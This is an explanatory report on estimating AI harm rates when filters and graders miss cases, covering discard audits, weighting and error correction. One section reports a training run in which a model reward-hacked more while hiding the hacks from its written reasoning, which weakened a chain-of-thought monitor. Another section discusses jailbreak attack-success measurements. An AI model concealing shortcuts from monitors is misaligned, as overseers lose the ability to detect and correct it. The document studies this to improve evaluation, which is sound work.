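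OpenAI ran the August model on the new tests retrospectively, so its scores come from new runs rather than simply from the failures that led to the selection. The model passed 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases. It may have failed the cases it passed here by chance in the original runs, or OpenAI may have drawn some cases from other models' failures. OpenAI does not estimate how much the selection affected the comparison.

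A developer can avoid favoring the new model by collecting prompts that either model failed and then running both models on them again. In the example, the two models would have the same failure rate. That rate would still be far above 6.8%, so the developer would also need a random sample of ordinary prompts to estimate how often either model fails in normal use.

### Removing ambiguous items

Test builders often remove items whose correct label is unclear. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training and testing filters on financial, medical and legal requests. They had three models from different developers assign each item to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful", and kept an item only if at least two models agreed on the category. This removed 4.8% of the specialist items they had generated.

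The rule removes an item when the three models assign it three different categories. At most one of those categories can be "unharmful", so at least two of the models labelled the item as a type of harm. The rule therefore removes only items that most of the models labelled harmful, and it can remove an item that all three labelled harmful. A simple majority vote between harmful and harmless would have kept all of these items and labelled them harmful.

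Removing a few difficult items from a test can improve a filter's results. Suppose a team generates 10,000 items, 5,000 of them harmful, and the rule removes 480 of the harmful ones. A filter catches 93% of the remaining 4,520 harmful items but would have caught only half of the 480. Its measured miss rate is 7%, but it would have been 11% on all 5,000.

Choi and colleagues also removed items whose final label contradicted the intended one. For example, they excluded a prompt they had meant to be harmless if the models labelled it harmful. Such prompts may be mistakes, but they may also be the ones a filter is most likely to get wrong.

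Experts then checked the labels on the 964 financial items in the 2,275-item test set. Their agreement with the models was very high, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. This is good evidence that the financial labels are accurate, but only for items that remained after the earlier steps. The experts were also auditing and refining labels the models had already assigned, which can produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. Choi and colleagues take the result as support for the medical and legal labels too, although no medical or legal experts checked them.

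Removing items can also make a test more accurate, because some prompts labelled harmful are not. The study of 17 attack methods used 160 requests written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined them and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that refused only the clear violation would have a 90% attack success rate without clearly violating the policy. The original study reported rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

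Evaluators cannot use disagreement among models to tell these harmless prompts from harmful prompts that are hard to classify. Someone has to compare each prompt with a written definition of harm. If the definition does not settle whether a prompt is harmful, the evaluator can keep the prompt and report a range. For example, if a chatbot fails on 10% of the prompts that remain after 4.8% have been removed, its failure rate on the full set is between 9.5% and 14.3%. The lower figure assumes that it would pass all the removed prompts, and the higher one that it would fail them all.

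### Sending experts only flagged responses

Automated red-teaming can produce far more responses than experts can read, so a classifier usually selects the ones they see. Wei and colleagues combined three detectors. The first detects keywords and text patterns, the second measures how closely a response resembles known failures, and the third detects unusual behavior, such as inconsistent answers to related prompts. Experts then confirmed the weaknesses that entered the final count.

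By that count, the software found 47 weaknesses across six categories, while three human experts given the same number of queries found 12. To estimate the false positive rate, Wei and colleagues had experts audit a stratified sample, drawn from each of the groups into which they had divided the material. None of their six reported metrics estimates how many failures the detectors missed. The 47 weaknesses are therefore confirmed finds, and the same responses could contain more.

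The paper reports that the detectors were 89% accurate overall, but accuracy is a poor measure of misses when failures are rare. If only 47 of 1,000 prompts had exposed a failure, a detector that never flagged anything would miss every failure and still be 95% accurate.

Further experiments in the paper suggest that individual detectors miss failures. The software found 47 weaknesses with all its detectors, 39 without the keyword detector, and 42 without the detector that compares responses with known failures. GPT-OSS-20B was the same in every run, so the lower counts do not mean it had become safer. A fourth detector might have raised the count above 47, though these results cannot show by how much.

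Detector errors may also have affected which prompts the software tried. It generated prompts in rounds, keeping and modifying those that the detectors scored highly or that added variety. If the detectors missed a type of failure, the software was less likely to keep and modify prompts that caused it. An expert who later read all the discarded responses might therefore find few examples of that failure, because the software had generated few prompts that would produce it. Selecting prompts this way could also exaggerate the software's advantage over other methods, since it favored prompts that produced failures these particular detectors recognize.

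The choice of classifier matters most in specialist subjects. OpenAI's moderation classifier had an F1 score of 0.5 out of 100 on the prompts in Choi and colleagues' test set, compared with 79 on a general benchmark. If at least a quarter of the specialist prompts were harmful, the classifier caught no more than about 1% of the harmful ones. Financial experts who read only the prompts it flagged would have seen almost none of the harm.

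### How the choice of grader moves the rate

Even if every response is graded, different graders can give different rates for the same responses. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested whether making language models faster by running fewer of their internal components weakens their refusals. They sent the same 472 harmful requests to the original and faster versions of several models. They graded the responses with two automated graders, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, and had people label some of them.

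For one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the attack success rate measured with Llama Guard 3 rose from 46.6% before the change to 65.0% after it, an increase of 18.4 percentage points. Results from the HarmBench classifier also indicated that refusals had weakened. With human labels, the rise was 13.6 points, about a quarter less than with Llama Guard 3. The net increase was about 87 requests based on Llama Guard 3's labels and 64 based on human labels.

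Random variation is unlikely to explain the 4.8-point gap between the human and automated estimates. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues repeatedly ran the original models with the prompts in a different order, the rate never changed by more than 2.75 points. The two annotators agreed on 97.3% of responses, so the human labels were fairly consistent. Graders can disagree much more than this. In Afrasyab's study of clinical answers, changing the grader nearly halved the measured improvement.

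The human labels in *SafeStart* also came from a selected set of responses. Annotators labelled 587 responses, including both answers to every request where Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict for Qwen1.5-MoE and one other model. This efficiently checks whether the reported changes were real, but it risks verification bias, because annotators would see changes that Llama Guard 3 missed only if the rest of the 587 happened to include them.

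Even when the same grader scores two systems, their measured rates are not comparable if its errors differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader misses 24% of successful attacks on the first system and 10% on the second, and that it wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks on the first and 30% on the second as successful.

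| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grader's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Reporting only the grader's accuracy would hide the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from a study in which Claude 2.1 often gave a distinctive safe reply that two graders mistook for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting a grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack method, since some attacks produce garbled responses that graders wrongly count as successes.

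### When training changes what a filter can detect

A filter's sensitivity can also fall because developers change the model it monitors. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026, provides an example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it at length. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage of the report about reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without properly doing the task.

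Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that reasoning for signs of a shortcut. Google analyzed a small training run, separate from its released models, in which training had put pressure on the reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

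A filter based only on those words would have made it appear that reward hacking had become much rarer. Even a filter that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a decrease when hacking had increased, because its sensitivity would have fallen from 88.8% at the start of training to 63.6% at the end. In the table, the number of hacks is assumed to have risen by 26%, in line with the change in the solutions.

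| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Share mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Reward hacks the filter catches | 89 | 80 |

The filter's count would fall by about 10% while the true number rose by 26%. Precision would be 100% throughout, so having experts grade the flagged cases would not reveal the error.

The 26% figure counts features of solutions, not confirmed hacks, so the size of the true increase is uncertain. Google also did a second run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than further training itself, caused the decline in mentions.

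The same problem could affect comparisons between released models. OpenAI's deception monitor, which flagged gpt-5-thinking less often than the older o3, also reads written reasoning. If a smaller share of the newer model's deception showed in its reasoning, part of the apparent improvement would come from the monitor's lower sensitivity. To check, a developer would need to measure the monitor's sensitivity separately for each model, using cases identified from the responses or actions and not from the reasoning.

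## Grading a random sample of what the filter discarded

An evaluator can estimate how much harm a filter missed by grading a random sample of the items it discarded. A few thousand items can represent a million. This check, called a discard audit, is a form of two-phase sampling, in which a researcher takes an easy measurement of every item and a harder one of a random subset. The method is much older than AI and began with surveys of household spending.

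### Origins in household surveys

In *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*, Neyman (1952) recounts a 1937 conference in Washington where Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox described a survey of American families' spending. Families could state their income quickly, but a full account of their spending took a long and expensive interview. The surveyors therefore asked a large random sample of families about income, then interviewed a smaller number from each income class. Friedman asked how large the two samples should be. Neyman had no answer at the time and published one in 1938.

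In Neyman's design, the large sample gives the share of families in each class, and the interviews give the average spending within each class. Multiplying each share by its average and adding the results gives the population average. With a filter, the two classes are the flagged items and the discarded items, and the grader's verdict replaces the interview. The shares are known exactly here, because the filter has labelled every item.

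Two-phase sampling does not always give a more precise estimate for the same money. In one of Neyman's numerical examples, where an interview cost four times as much as the cheap question, the two-phase design had a variance (the square of the standard error) about 6% larger than spending the whole budget on interviews. When an interview cost 40 times as much, interviews alone had a variance 46% larger than the two-phase design. Kono (1950) added in *Note on the double sampling method* that the design has no advantage if the cheap measurement is unrelated to the expensive one. A keyword search costs almost nothing compared with an expert's time, so the cost difference in AI evaluations is usually more than large enough for two-phase sampling.

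### Weighting by selection probability

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which items have different chances of selection. Their estimator, which the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* sets out, divides each measured value by the item's chance of selection and adds up the results. For a count of harmful items, this gives

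estimated number of harmful items = sum of *y* / *π* over all graded items,

where *y* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and *π* is the probability that the evaluator would select that item for grading.

Suppose a harmful conversation has a 1 in 99 chance of being selected. If the evaluator selects it, it counts as 99 conversations, and otherwise it counts as none, so on average it adds exactly 1 to the estimate. The same is true of every harmful conversation, whatever its chance of selection, while harmless ones always add 0. If the evaluator repeated the audit many times, the estimates would average out to the true number of harmful conversations.

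The weighted estimate is right on average even if the filter flags conversations at random, though a poor filter makes it less precise. Dividing the reported rate by the filter's sensitivity, by contrast, gives the right answer only if the evaluator knows the sensitivity on the same population.

The reasoning requires that the grader's verdicts are correct and that every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for grading. A pipeline without an audit fails the second requirement because discarded items have no chance of reaching the grader. An evaluator who reads only the discards that look suspicious also fails it, because the other discards' chances of selection are unknown. The estimate covers only the collection the evaluator samples from. In the count of scheming incidents on X, for example, auditing the cheap model's discards could not uncover posts that the keyword search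 never collected.

### A worked audit

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000,000 conversations. The filter flags 10,000, and a perfect grader finds that 800 of those are harmful, so the reported rate is 0.08%. The evaluator then draws 10,000 of the 990,000 discarded conversations at random, and the grader finds that 4 are harmful.

| | Conversations | Graded | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
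|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Discarded | 990,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 99 | 396 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 804 | | 1,196 |

The estimated harm rate is 0.12%, about 50% higher than the reported rate. The filter's estimated sensitivity is 67% (800 of 1,196 harmful cases).

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four finds. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 108 to 1,014 missed conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.18%, and the filter's sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 88%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give 10 to 782. That range is too low at both ends because the shortcut assumes a symmetrical distribution, and the distribution of a small count is lopsided.

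The precision depends mainly on how many harmful items the evaluator finds, not on how many it grades. If the evaluator graded 40,000 discards and found 16 harmful, the estimate would still be 396, but the interval would shrink to 226–643. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as much grading.

#### When the audit finds nothing

The filter may have discarded harmful items even if graders find none in a random sample of the discards. If a share *p* of the discarded items is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no harmful items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If graders find no harmful items in a sample of 10,000, the harmful share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 297 of the 990,000 discarded items. The true rate could then be 0.11% instead of the reported 0.08%.

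The rule of three gives a one-sided 95% limit. The interval for four finds is two-sided, with 2.5% of the probability at each end, and by that stricter standard the limit after zero finds would be about 365. An evaluator should therefore state which kind of limit a report uses.

By the same rule, the evaluator would need to grade about 37,000 discards and find no misses to conclude that the filter missed fewer than 80 conversations, a tenth of the number it caught.

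### Choosing which items to grade

The standard rule for dividing a fixed budget among groups of items is to make each group's sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, divided by the square root of the cost per item. This is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper, although *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* traces the idea to Gram in 1883.

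In the worked audit, the rule assigns most of the grading to discarded conversations, which is the opposite of what most pipelines do. For a group in which a share *p* is harmful, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.27 for the flagged conversations and 0.02 for the discarded ones, but there are 99 times as many discarded ones. An evaluator who can grade 20,000 conversations should therefore grade about 2,400 flagged ones and 17,600 discarded ones.

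| How the evaluator uses 20,000 gradings | Standard error of the estimated 1,196 |
|---|---:|
| Random sample of all conversations, ignoring the filter | 242 |
| All 10,000 flagged and 10,000 discarded | 197 |
| 2,400 flagged and 17,600 discarded | 156 |

Much of the work of grading every flagged conversation adds little to a rate estimate, because a sample gives a good estimate of the share that is harmful. Grading them all makes sense for someone who wants to collect examples or act on each case.

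#### Oversampling near misses

Most filters produce a score, so the evaluator can also divide the discards into near misses, which scored just below the threshold, and the rest. Near misses are more likely to be harmful. Suppose 50,000 of the 990,000 discards are near misses and contain 300 of the 396 missed harmful conversations, while the other 940,000 contain 96. The table compares three ways of dividing an audit of 10,000 discards between the two groups.

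| Near misses graded | Low-scored items graded | Standard error of the estimated 396 | Low-scored harm still possible after zero finds there |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 505 | 9,495 | 197 | 297 |
| 2,900 | 7,100 | 132 | 397 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 144 | 564 |

The first row shows what a simple random sample would give on average. The second row follows Neyman's rule and cuts the standard error by a third. The third row divides the audit equally, which is less precise than the second and almost doubles the amount of harm that could remain hidden among the low-scored items.

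The last column matters because the standard error can be misleading when the sample contains very few harmful conversations. With an equal split, the evaluator would expect to find 0.5 harmful conversations among the 5,000 low-scored ones, so there is a 60% chance of finding none. If none turn up, the usual formula gives that group an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. The evaluator would then report about 300 missed harmful conversations in total, give or take 100, although the low-scored group alone could contain up to 564.

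A filter's designers are also least likely to have anticipated the harm it scores low, such as a new type of scam or a conversation in a language the filter handles badly. The best allocation depends on how common such cases are, which the evaluator does not know before the audit. Neyman recommended a small preliminary sample for this reason. An evaluator without one can draw most of the audit sample from the low-scored group and accept a slightly larger standard error.

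### Letting the score set the odds

An evaluator can give every item some chance of being graded and use the filter's score only to raise or lower that chance. This replaces flagging items above a threshold and auditing the rest. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures policy-violating content this way and has run the system daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes the design.

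Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating posts, so a post that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody saw. If *C* is a post's number of views that day and *Y* is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other, the target is the sum of *CY* over all posts divided by the sum of *C*. The system draws posts with a probability *p* proportional to

*C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*),

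where *s* is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and scores affect the odds, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant *ε* keeps every probability above zero. New posts without a score receive a substitute, such as the day's median, so they can enter the sample too.

A language model that can read images then labels each drawn post according to a written policy. The estimate divides each post's contribution by its probability:

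estimated prevalence = sum of (*CY*/*p*) / sum of (*C*/*p*).

With both exponents at 1, the views cancel and each drawn post is weighted by the inverse of its score. Suppose a sample contains 100 posts with a score of 0.5, of which 20 violate the policy, and 900 with a score of 0.05, of which 3 do. The raw share of violating posts is 2.3%. The weights of the violating posts add up to 20/0.5 + 3/0.05 = 100, and the three low-scored posts contribute 60 of that. The weights of all posts add up to 100/0.5 + 900/0.05 = 18,200, so the estimated prevalence is 0.55%.

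#### What the score adds

Using the score raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone at the same labelling budget. The company keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Its published budgets range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, with which it can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% between weekly averages.

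The paper also tests the design on an artificial population of 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of which are violating. With samples of 10,000, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1.

The interval widens because a strong tilt towards high scores gives low-scored posts tiny selection probabilities and therefore very large weights. One such post in the sample can dominate the day's estimate. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted posts that would give about the same precision. In the simulation, the effective sample size fell to about 800 of the 10,000 posts at a *γ* of 2, and to about 100 at a *γ* of 4. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*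 proposes limiting the effect of very small selection probabilities. This reduces the overall error but can introduce some bias, because the weights no longer exactly match the true probabilities.

In another simulation, as the score became outdated and got worse at separating violating posts from others, the confidence interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. In a pipeline with a threshold, the same decline in the score would lower the filter's sensitivity and make harm appear to fall. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side. So far it has seen modest changes in the width of the interval and no jumps in the estimated level.

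#### Reusing the labels

Pinterest also uses these labels to compare versions of its product. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divide posts into bands by score and use the daily labels to estimate the share of each band that belongs to a category. They then apply those shares to the mix of scores in each experiment, without labelling any new posts. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time.

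Reusing the labels assumes that a given score means the same thing in the experiment as in general traffic, an assumption that random sampling had made unnecessary. In one experiment, Pinterest removed high-scoring posts in two categories. The reused labels showed falls of 27% and 36%, whereas direct labelling showed falls of 19% and 24%. Both methods found an improvement, but reusing the labels made it look larger. An evaluator who judges a new safeguard with the same scores it uses to block content should allow for a similar error.

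### What psychiatric surveys learned

Psychiatric researchers have used two-phase designs for decades. They give many people a short questionnaire, and clinicians then examine those who score above a cutoff. People below the cutoff, called screen-negatives, correspond to a filter's discards, and these surveys have often examined too few of them or none.

Prince (2009), in *The 10/66 dementia research group*, found such problems in several surveys of dementia in India. A survey of 24,488 people in Mumbai included nobody who had screened negative in its clinical phase. One in rural Kerala did not weight its results properly, and one in Ballabgarh did not weight them. Prince concluded that such surveys underestimate how common dementia is and overstate the precision of their estimates.

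The size of the error varies. According to *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*, the estimates from two Brazilian surveys almost doubled after weighting. In India, however, Prince's group later examined everyone in two areas without screening them first. Using the same standard diagnostic criteria, the group found dementia in only 0.9% and 0.8% of people aged 65 and over, no higher than the older figures. Its own broader criteria gave 7.5% and 10.6%. The definition of dementia therefore affected the Indian estimates far more than the omission of people who had screened negative, and grading a sample of the discards cannot settle a dispute about definitions.

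Some researchers have assumed that nobody below the cutoff was ill. *Sexual minority status and symptoms of psychosis*, an analysis of a 2007 survey in England, treated all 7,090 people who screened negative as free of psychosis. If one in 200 of them had been ill, the analysis would have missed 35 people. A review of school surveys, *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings*, found the same assumption in some studies, while in others researchers examined a random sample of the children the first stage had ruled out.

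Surveys that examine screen-negatives often include only a few of them. For Australia's 2010 psychosis survey, clinicians and researchers interviewed 1,825 people who had screened positive and 164 who had screened negative, according to *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity*. By the rule of three, even if all 164 had been free of psychosis, up to 1.8% of the screen-negatives could still have had it. By contrast, for a German survey described in *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany*, researchers interviewed everyone who screened positive and a random half of those who screened negative, so each screen-negative they interviewed counted twice.

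Some surveys also base the chance of a full examination on the score, much as Pinterest does. *Study protocol* describes a planned survey of autism among psychiatric inpatients in which a patient's chance of a clinical assessment depends on a questionnaire score. The researchers chose this over a single cutoff so they could estimate prevalence for the whole group. England's 2014 psychiatric survey used the same approach.

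People can also drop out between the two phases. *Epidemiology of dementia in Central Africa (EPIDEMCA)* warns that people with dementia may move, die or refuse before a clinician can diagnose them. Stored conversations remain available, but an AI grader may refuse to judge some of them, as happened in *UDHRBench*. The evaluator can send those conversations to a person or another model.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

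Lawyers in the United States face a similar problem when a lawsuit requires a company to hand over relevant documents. The company may hold millions of documents, so its lawyers search by keyword or train a model to pick out the relevant ones. The documents left behind are called the "null set", and the share of them that is relevant is called the "elusion". Reviewers estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set.

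In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a drug company objected that reviewing a random sample of the documents its search had discarded would be expensive and burdensome. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the test anyway, noting that the company had given no evidence of the cost and could return if it had some. The judge also saw no reason to limit the test to searches by trained models, since keyword searches miss documents too.

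The plaintiffs had proposed a sample of about 2,400 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. This standard is common in opinion polls but poorly suited to rare items, because 2 percentage points of a null set of a million documents is 20,000 documents.

A later case, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, shows the difficulty with real numbers. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the company reported a figure of 590,706 documents and found two more relevant documents in a null-set sample of 2,397. If 590,706 is the size of the null set, the sample implies that the company missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60 to 1,780. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the company had already produced.

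A filter can therefore have low elusion and poor sensitivity. In the audit of a million conversations, elusion was 0.04%, yet the filter had missed a third of the harmful conversations. The Illinois ruling quotes a commentator who thought a search reasonable if less than 5% of the null set was relevant. By that standard, a filter could catch 800 harmful conversations, discard 49,000 others, and still pass. Evaluators should convert elusion into an estimated number of missed items and compare it with the number found.

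Legal reviewers like the test partly because it is simple. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that measuring sensitivity with a random sample of the whole collection requires a very large sample when relevant documents are rare. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overstate sensitivity. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have accepted or rejected, because reviewers also make mistakes. In *Deal Genius*, according to the law firm Sidley, the null set included the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected. An AI evaluator can similarly have a second grader check some of the flagged items that the first grader cleared.

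### Objections to discard audits

#### Cost

Grading 10,000 discards doubles the work in the example, and nearly all of those conversations are harmless. An evaluator can offset much of the extra work by grading fewer flagged items, and can also spread it out by grading 2,000 discards a month for five months. The monthly schedule estimates the five-month average about as precisely as grading 10,000 at once, but the estimate for any single month is much less precise.

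Cheaper graders have also weakened this objection. Pinterest says labels from a language model cost about 95% less than human review, and its system labels more than a million items a day. Long conversations cost more to grade than single posts, and an expert may still have to judge difficult medical or legal cases. But an evaluator who can afford to have a strong model read 10,000 flagged conversations can usually afford to have it read a few thousand discarded ones.

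#### Privacy

An audit exposes private conversations that a filter had correctly judged harmless. Pinterest avoids much of this problem because it grades posts rather than private conversations, does so without users' identities, and uses the labels only for measurement, never to act against a user.

A chatbot evaluator can reduce the intrusion by using scores to choose the sample. In Pinterest's simulation, a sample drawn by views alone contained one violating post in 200, and using the score raised the rate to about one in 53. The evaluator could therefore find the same number of harmful items while reading about a quarter as much material.

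Another safeguard comes from elusion tests. In the Illinois case, the company was to review the sample and hand over only the relevant documents it found, so its opponents would never see the rest. An outside evaluator could likewise decide how large the audit sample should be and how to draw it, while the AI company graded it and published the counts, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's grading.

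#### Grader error

The most serious objection is that the weights multiply the grader's mistakes. In the example, each discarded conversation that the grader marks as harmful adds 99 to the estimate. If the grader wrongly marks one in 2,500 harmless conversations as harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about four false positives, which could account for all 396 of the estimated missed conversations.

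Pinterest reached the same conclusion about its own system when it analysed labelling errors. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of all measured violations are false. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured prevalence would be 90% too high. Missed violations distort the estimate less, since missing 10% of them can lower it by at most 10%. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

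False positives are fairly easy to remove because there are few positives to check. Several experts could read four conversations in an hour. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate jumps. It has the model relabel the same posts and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to specialists.

Harm that the grader misses is harder to correct for, since a subtle case that got past the filter may get past the grader too. If the grader recognized only half of the harmful discards, the four it found would imply 792 missed conversations instead of 396. To measure how much the grader misses, experts would have to read discards that it had cleared. If they read 1,000 of these and found no harm, then by the rule of three up to 0.3% could still be harmful, or 2,970 of the 990,000.

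The choice of grader can also shift the estimate. Pinterest compared several models with a single trained reviewer in one policy area, using specialists' labels as the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. A majority vote of three models had a sensitivity 5 points lower than the reviewer's, but also a lower false positive rate. An evaluator who changes graders between audits should have the old and new graders grade the same sample at least once.

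An evaluator can also correct the estimate using the grader's error rates, if those rates were measured on suitable items. Pinterest has people check a random part of the daily sample and weights the results as it does the main estimate. It publishes the uncorrected figure unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a prevalence of 0.1%, that limit is 0.01%, and to show that a grader stays below it, an evaluator would need to test about 30,000 harmless items and find no false positives.

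## Correcting rates with a judge's known error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can estimate the true rate from the reported one. The error rates usually come from a calibration set, a collection of items that both the grader and human experts have labelled. Most of the recent work on this correction concerns AI graders, which researchers call judges.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

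Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical screening tests. For a single grader who reads every item, the earlier formula for the reported rate simplifies to

reported rate = false positive rate + true rate × (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The evaluator subtracts the false positive rate from both sides and divides by the bracket. Since the false positive rate is one minus the specificity, the result is

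true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is equally likely to mark harmful and harmless items as harmful. The formula fails when *J* is 0 because the verdicts contain no information about harm.

In the earlier example, a grader with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity read all 100,000 conversations and reported a harm rate of 1.198%. The correction gives (0.01198 + 0.99 − 1) / (1 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.2%, the true rate.

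The correction also works for a filter followed by a grader if the evaluator uses the error rates of the whole pipeline. That pipeline's measured rate was 0.16%, with an overall sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.02%, so the corrected rate is (0.16% − 0.02%) / (70% − 0.02%) = 0.2%. But the evaluator can learn the 70% sensitivity only by grading some of the discarded items, because of verification bias.

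#### Why rare harms are difficult

When a harm is rare, a small change in the judge's specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. The table applies the correction to the same reported rate of 1.198%, assuming perfect sensitivity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---:|---:|
| 99.1% | 0.30% |
| 99.0% | 0.20% |
| 98.9% | 0.10% |
| 98.8% | just below zero |

Raising the assumed false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point halves the estimate, and raising it by two tenths reduces it to about zero. This happens because about 1,000 of the 1,198 marked conversations are false positives, so even a small error in their number is large compared with the 200 real cases. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters much less. If the evaluator assumed 90% instead of 100%, the corrected rate would be 0.22% instead of 0.20%.

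Few calibration sets are large enough to measure specificity this precisely. To estimate a 1% false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, experts would have to label about 38,000 harmless items.

### Including the uncertainty of the error rates

An evaluator who treats estimated error rates as exact will report too narrow an interval. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty of the calibration set to that of the graded items:

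variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

Here *r* is the reported rate among *n* graded items, *p* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful items. The 95% interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, cut off at 0% and 100%.

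The next table applies this formula to the 100,000 conversations, assuming that the evaluator knows the sensitivity is perfect.

| Harmless items in the calibration set | 95% interval for the 0.2% estimate |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0% to 0.83% |
| 10,000 | 0% to 0.41% |
| 100,000 | 0.11% to 0.29% |
| Unlimited | 0.13% to 0.27% |

With 1,000 harmless items, the corrected rate is still consistent with the chatbot having caused no harm. Grading more conversations would barely help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

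Lee and colleagues also refine the interval for small samples by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each half of the calibration set. This adjustment matters when the harm is rare. With 1,000 harmless items, it raises the false positives from 10 to 11, which moves the center of the interval from 0.2% to about 0.1%.

The formula also shows how to divide calibration labels between harmful and harmless items. For a harm rate of 0.2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the variance is lowest with about 165 harmless items for every harmful one. An evenly split calibration set, like many test sets, would use half its labels to estimate sensitivity, which hardly affects the result here. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, for example ten items of each kind.

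They tested the interval in simulations of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded items and 200 calibration items. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives canceled out.

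They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the chatbot. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

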